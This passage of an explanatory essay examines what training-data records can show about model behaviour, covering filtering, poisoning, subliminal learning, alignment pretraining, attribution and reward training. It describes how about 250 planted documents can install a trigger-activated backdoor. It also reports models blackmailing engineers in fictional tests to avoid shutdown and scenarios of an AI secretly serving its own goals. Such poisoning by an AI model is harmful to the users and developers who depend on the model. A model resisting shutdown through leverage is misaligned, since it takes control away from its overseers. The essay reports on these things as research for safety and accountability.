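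The verifier also has to see some of the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a method that removes this requirement. It produces a mathematical proof that the developer trained the model correctly on the data it committed to, and the proof reveals nothing else about the data. Anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Large language models have hundreds of times as many weights and often need hundreds of thousands of steps.

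### What the hashes leave out

A successful proof supports the claim that a model came from the stated data. It does not show whether the people concerned agreed to the use, because pirated and licensed novels can both be hashed.

The developer could hash each text together with a permission record, which might include the web address, the capture date, the licence and the site's robots.txt on that day. A verifier could then confirm that nobody had changed the record since training. But the hash would not show whether the recorded licence was genuine, so someone would still have to check with the rights holder, or at least the original source.

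Searching a list of hashes for a particular work is also unreliable, because an ordinary hash matches only exact copies. An auditor who can read the text can find altered copies too.

### Trade secrets and confidential audits

Developers object that detailed disclosure would show competitors how they choose their data, which is expensive to work out and easy to copy. This concern is legitimate, because a full list of sources with their proportions could save a rival many failed experiments. Developers also have a legal motive for secrecy. The Law Society of Ireland notes that public disclosures could expose them to claims outside the EU, but the risk of being sued for unlawful use is not a good reason to withhold the information.

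This argument against publishing everything does not rule out showing the data to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. A newspaper could give the auditor its articles. The auditor could then search the data for them on the developer's computers, including altered copies, and report only how many it found, so competitors would learn very little. If the developer had committed to its data with hashes and a verifier had repeated parts of the training, the auditor could also be fairly confident that the model was trained on this data.

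*The New York Times* has already done something similar. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, its experts searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that the search had taken more than 150 hours and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of the results, apparently by accident. So a confidential search is possible, but this one required a lawsuit that few photographers or bloggers could afford, and OpenAI controlled the computers.

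The AI Office could arrange such searches more cheaply, since it can already demand information from developers, but the Commission has ruled out checks for individual works under the summary rule. Under the Commission's voluntary alternative, developers answer questions about their own data. An independent auditor would be more credible, but somebody would have to pay for the work and limit the number of searches, because a competitor that could submit unlimited lists of websites might reconstruct much of the dataset from the answers.

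## Poisoning and filtering experiments: what data records show about behaviour

If a confidential audit identified every text a model was trained on, a developer might use the results to support any of three alignment claims: that the model lacks dangerous knowledge because the data contained none, that nobody planted a hidden behaviour in the model, or that one of its traits comes from particular texts. Researchers have tested such claims by training models on data they controlled.

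### Leaving out dangerous biology

The evidence is strongest for missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological weapons before training others. To do this, they compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and discarded any training document that contained at least two of those terms.

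The word list flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. In one version, a second program checked the content of the documents flagged in the final stage and classified nearly half of them as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96 percent. The team replaced the removed documents with other text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

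O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge also used in unlearning research. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so the team dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, where models rated each answer without seeing the others, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

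A few hundred steps of further training usually undo protections that a developer adds to a finished, downloadable model. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the removed material even after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about it. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the effect of a rival method applied to the finished unfiltered model.

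The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering failed as a protection when the team supplied the missing information with the question. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's abstract, which contained the answer. A model connected to a search engine could also use facts that its developer had kept out of the training data. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

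Complete data records could support the claim that a model did not learn certain facts in training, but they could not show that the model is unable to help someone who already has those facts. An auditor would also need the data itself, because a developer's statement that it ran a filter does not show what the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed.

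Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, but that a model can be rude or too compliant without having learned it from particular texts.

### A few hundred planted documents

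A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker could try to plant one by publishing pages for crawlers to collect. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of every size they tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number of planted documents needed stayed about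 the same even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. If 250 documents were also enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, the planted text would be one token in 36 million, but the experiment tested only much smaller training sets.

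The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and when it fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Commercial models go through a lot of further training before release, so a backdoor planted in web text might not survive.

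Data records can help against such attacks, but only in limited ways:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and licence | An unusual number of documents from one unknown site | Planted text on a well-known site |
| Hash | A file that someone changed after the hash was recorded | A file that was already poisoned |
| Dated snapshots | When a page changed, and which crawls contain the new version | Which of billions of ordinary changes was malicious |

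LAION's hashes can reveal that a picture at an old address has been replaced, but they would still match a picture that was malicious from the start. An attacker could also write malicious pages, publish them under an open licence and allow all crawlers. The pages would have an accurate provenance record and genuine permission for use, and a proof of training would confirm that the developer had used exactly these pages.

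The records become much more useful once somebody discovers the trigger. An auditor can then find the documents that contain it, look for others from the same source and warn developers who used the same crawl. Until then, the auditor does not know what to search for, and ordinary tests of the model are unlikely to include the trigger.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Some traits can spread through text in which no reader would find them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

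1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", typically a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

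Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers then moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which can also change its answers about animals.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. When Nief and colleagues tested it with wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers if the test began with the same standard instructions as the training examples. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9 percent, close to the 8.9 percent before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a smaller model while training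 all the weights, so it does not depend on LoRA.

They also disagree about whether the two models must be closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on answers to general instructions from a more skilled copy of itself. It improved by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student from a different model family did not improve.

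Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points, although a few of these students gained far more. A smaller experiment could easily miss an effect of that size, which makes the conflicting results easier to reconcile.

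An auditor who read the number lists would find no sign of the preference for cats. A record of which model wrote the lists and how its developer had trained it would be more useful. Testing the teacher may not be enough either, because in another experiment by Tang and colleagues, teachers with equally strong preferences passed them on to different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference.

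### What models learn from texts about AI

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to films about murderous computers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether these descriptions affect a model's behaviour. They varied the text about AI in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Some models were also trained on invented documents, about 1 percent of the training text, in which an AI behaved well or badly in a difficult situation.

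The team then gave the models a choice between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One asked whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. These are the shares of bad choices before any safety training:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
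| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, and it also helped in scenarios the examples did not cover. Even after identical safety training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

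But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after safety training. An auditor who knew only the pretraining data would probably have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. They tested small models on simple two-way choices and did not repeat the training runs because of the cost, so the size of these effects in a commercial model is uncertain.

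Anthropic suspects a similar cause for a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they fell back on expectations from pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. In support, they report that the model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. They cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on positive stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

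This shows that stories can change a model's behaviour, but not that earlier stories caused the blackmail, because good examples might have reduced it whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues inferred the source from experiments and did not trace the behaviour to any particular book or web page.

### Predicting behaviour from the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether someone can read a dataset and predict what it will do to a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. For each combination of model, dataset and behaviour, a forecaster had to predict whether the training would clearly increase the behaviour.

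On a test where guessing scores 50 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 percent and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0 percent when asked directly. Chen and colleagues scored 69.7 percent by dividing the task. An AI system read a sample of the data and rated how consistently and broadly the sample encouraged bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how common the behaviour was in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it.

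The data therefore helps predict behaviour, but a forecast that is wrong three times in ten is not accurate enough to justify approving a model. Most of the datasets in this experiment also had only about 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues did not test pretraining data, which is far larger and more varied.

### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Tracing starts from a model's answer and looks for the training documents responsible. Because retraining without each document in turn would cost far too much, researchers use influence functions to estimate the result:

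influence = (gradient of the answer) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document)

A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would alter the model's prediction of a text. If the gradients for the answer and the document are similar, the document gets a high score. The middle term, H⁻¹, corrects for how sharply the model's overall performance responds to different weight changes. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

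In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether such methods find the right documents. They trained small models with and without sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. Then they took cases that only the models trained with those sentences got right and used the methods to find the most influential sentences.

Up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences for one grammatical pattern contained that pattern. For facts, the share was at most 35 percent. If the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, many of the other sentences mentioned only Paris or only France. Such sentences may have helped the model, but an author who expected payment whenever a model used a fact from their article could easily lose out to someone who had only mentioned Paris. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unfair compensation" and "unwarranted blame".

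Tracing a fact a model has learned back to its training documents is harder when many documents contain it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. A method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when there was one per fact, but under 10 percent when there were 50 differently worded ones. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced this almost to zero.

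Part of the problem is that the methods average over a whole document, while the evidence may be in a few words. The usual calculation also multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A word the model predicts with 99 percent probability therefore counts for a hundredth of its unscaled value, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored only the most relevant words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

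That is a large improvement, but it was measured on facts added by fine-tuning, where the correct answer was known. For ordinary models, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that finding the most influential data "remains a fundamental open problem". A trait such as flattery may be even harder to trace than a fact, because no single sentence states it.

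### Text written by other models

Even perfect records of every public pool would leave out part of what shapes a model, because developers increasingly train on text written by other models. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six models to write nearly 15 million documents. Two of the six were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose training data is not public. For documents written by those two, a record can name the model but not the people whose writing it was trained on.

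*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, points out that text written by one model and used to train another can carry over biases and even proprietary content from the first model's training data. If a newspaper opts out of one developer's crawl, its reporting could still reach that developer through text written by another developer's model. Through subliminal learning, the text may also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. Model-written pages also end up in web archives, which record a page's address but not whether a person wrote it.

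### Training by reward

In the later stages of training, the model often writes answers, people or programs score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The records of a public pool contain nothing about this stage, because the answers come from the model and the scores from the developer.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that arose this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of those mentioning goblins. OpenAI found that the scoring system for this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked.

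The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it believes that training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit. Someone who searched Common Crawl for the cause would have found many mentions of goblins, but these did not explain the habit.

A teacher's scores can have a similar effect. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the training text, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each possible next word. The team removed text that mentioned the chosen animal, but the student still acquired the teacher's preference. A complete copy of the text would not have included the probabilities the student learned from.

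### How records help to find a fault

Records are more useful for explaining a known fault than for ruling out unknown ones. OpenAI could solve the goblin problem because it had kept the scores and the fine-tuning examples. It removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, though too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Outsiders could count mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers but could not inspect the scores.

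*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced some models' habit of rejecting true statements to particular examples in the data used after pretraining. Removing examples that rejected false statements, or adding ones that accepted true statements, reduced the habit. This is much stronger evidence than an influence score, because the researchers changed the data and saw the behaviour change.

Such experiments are easier to build on when the original records are public. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor on Pythia, a family of open models whose makers had published the code and the weights saved at many points in training, so they could restart from the halfway point instead of paying for a full run. Tice and colleagues also saved money by using O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model for comparison.

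Public models also let others find mistakes in the records. Tang and colleagues wanted to compare Pythia models labelled as starting from different random weights, but found that the released models did not differ in this way. They therefore trained two new models with different starting weights, following the original set-up as closely as they could. If they had relied on the label, they would have drawn conclusions about a difference that did not exist.
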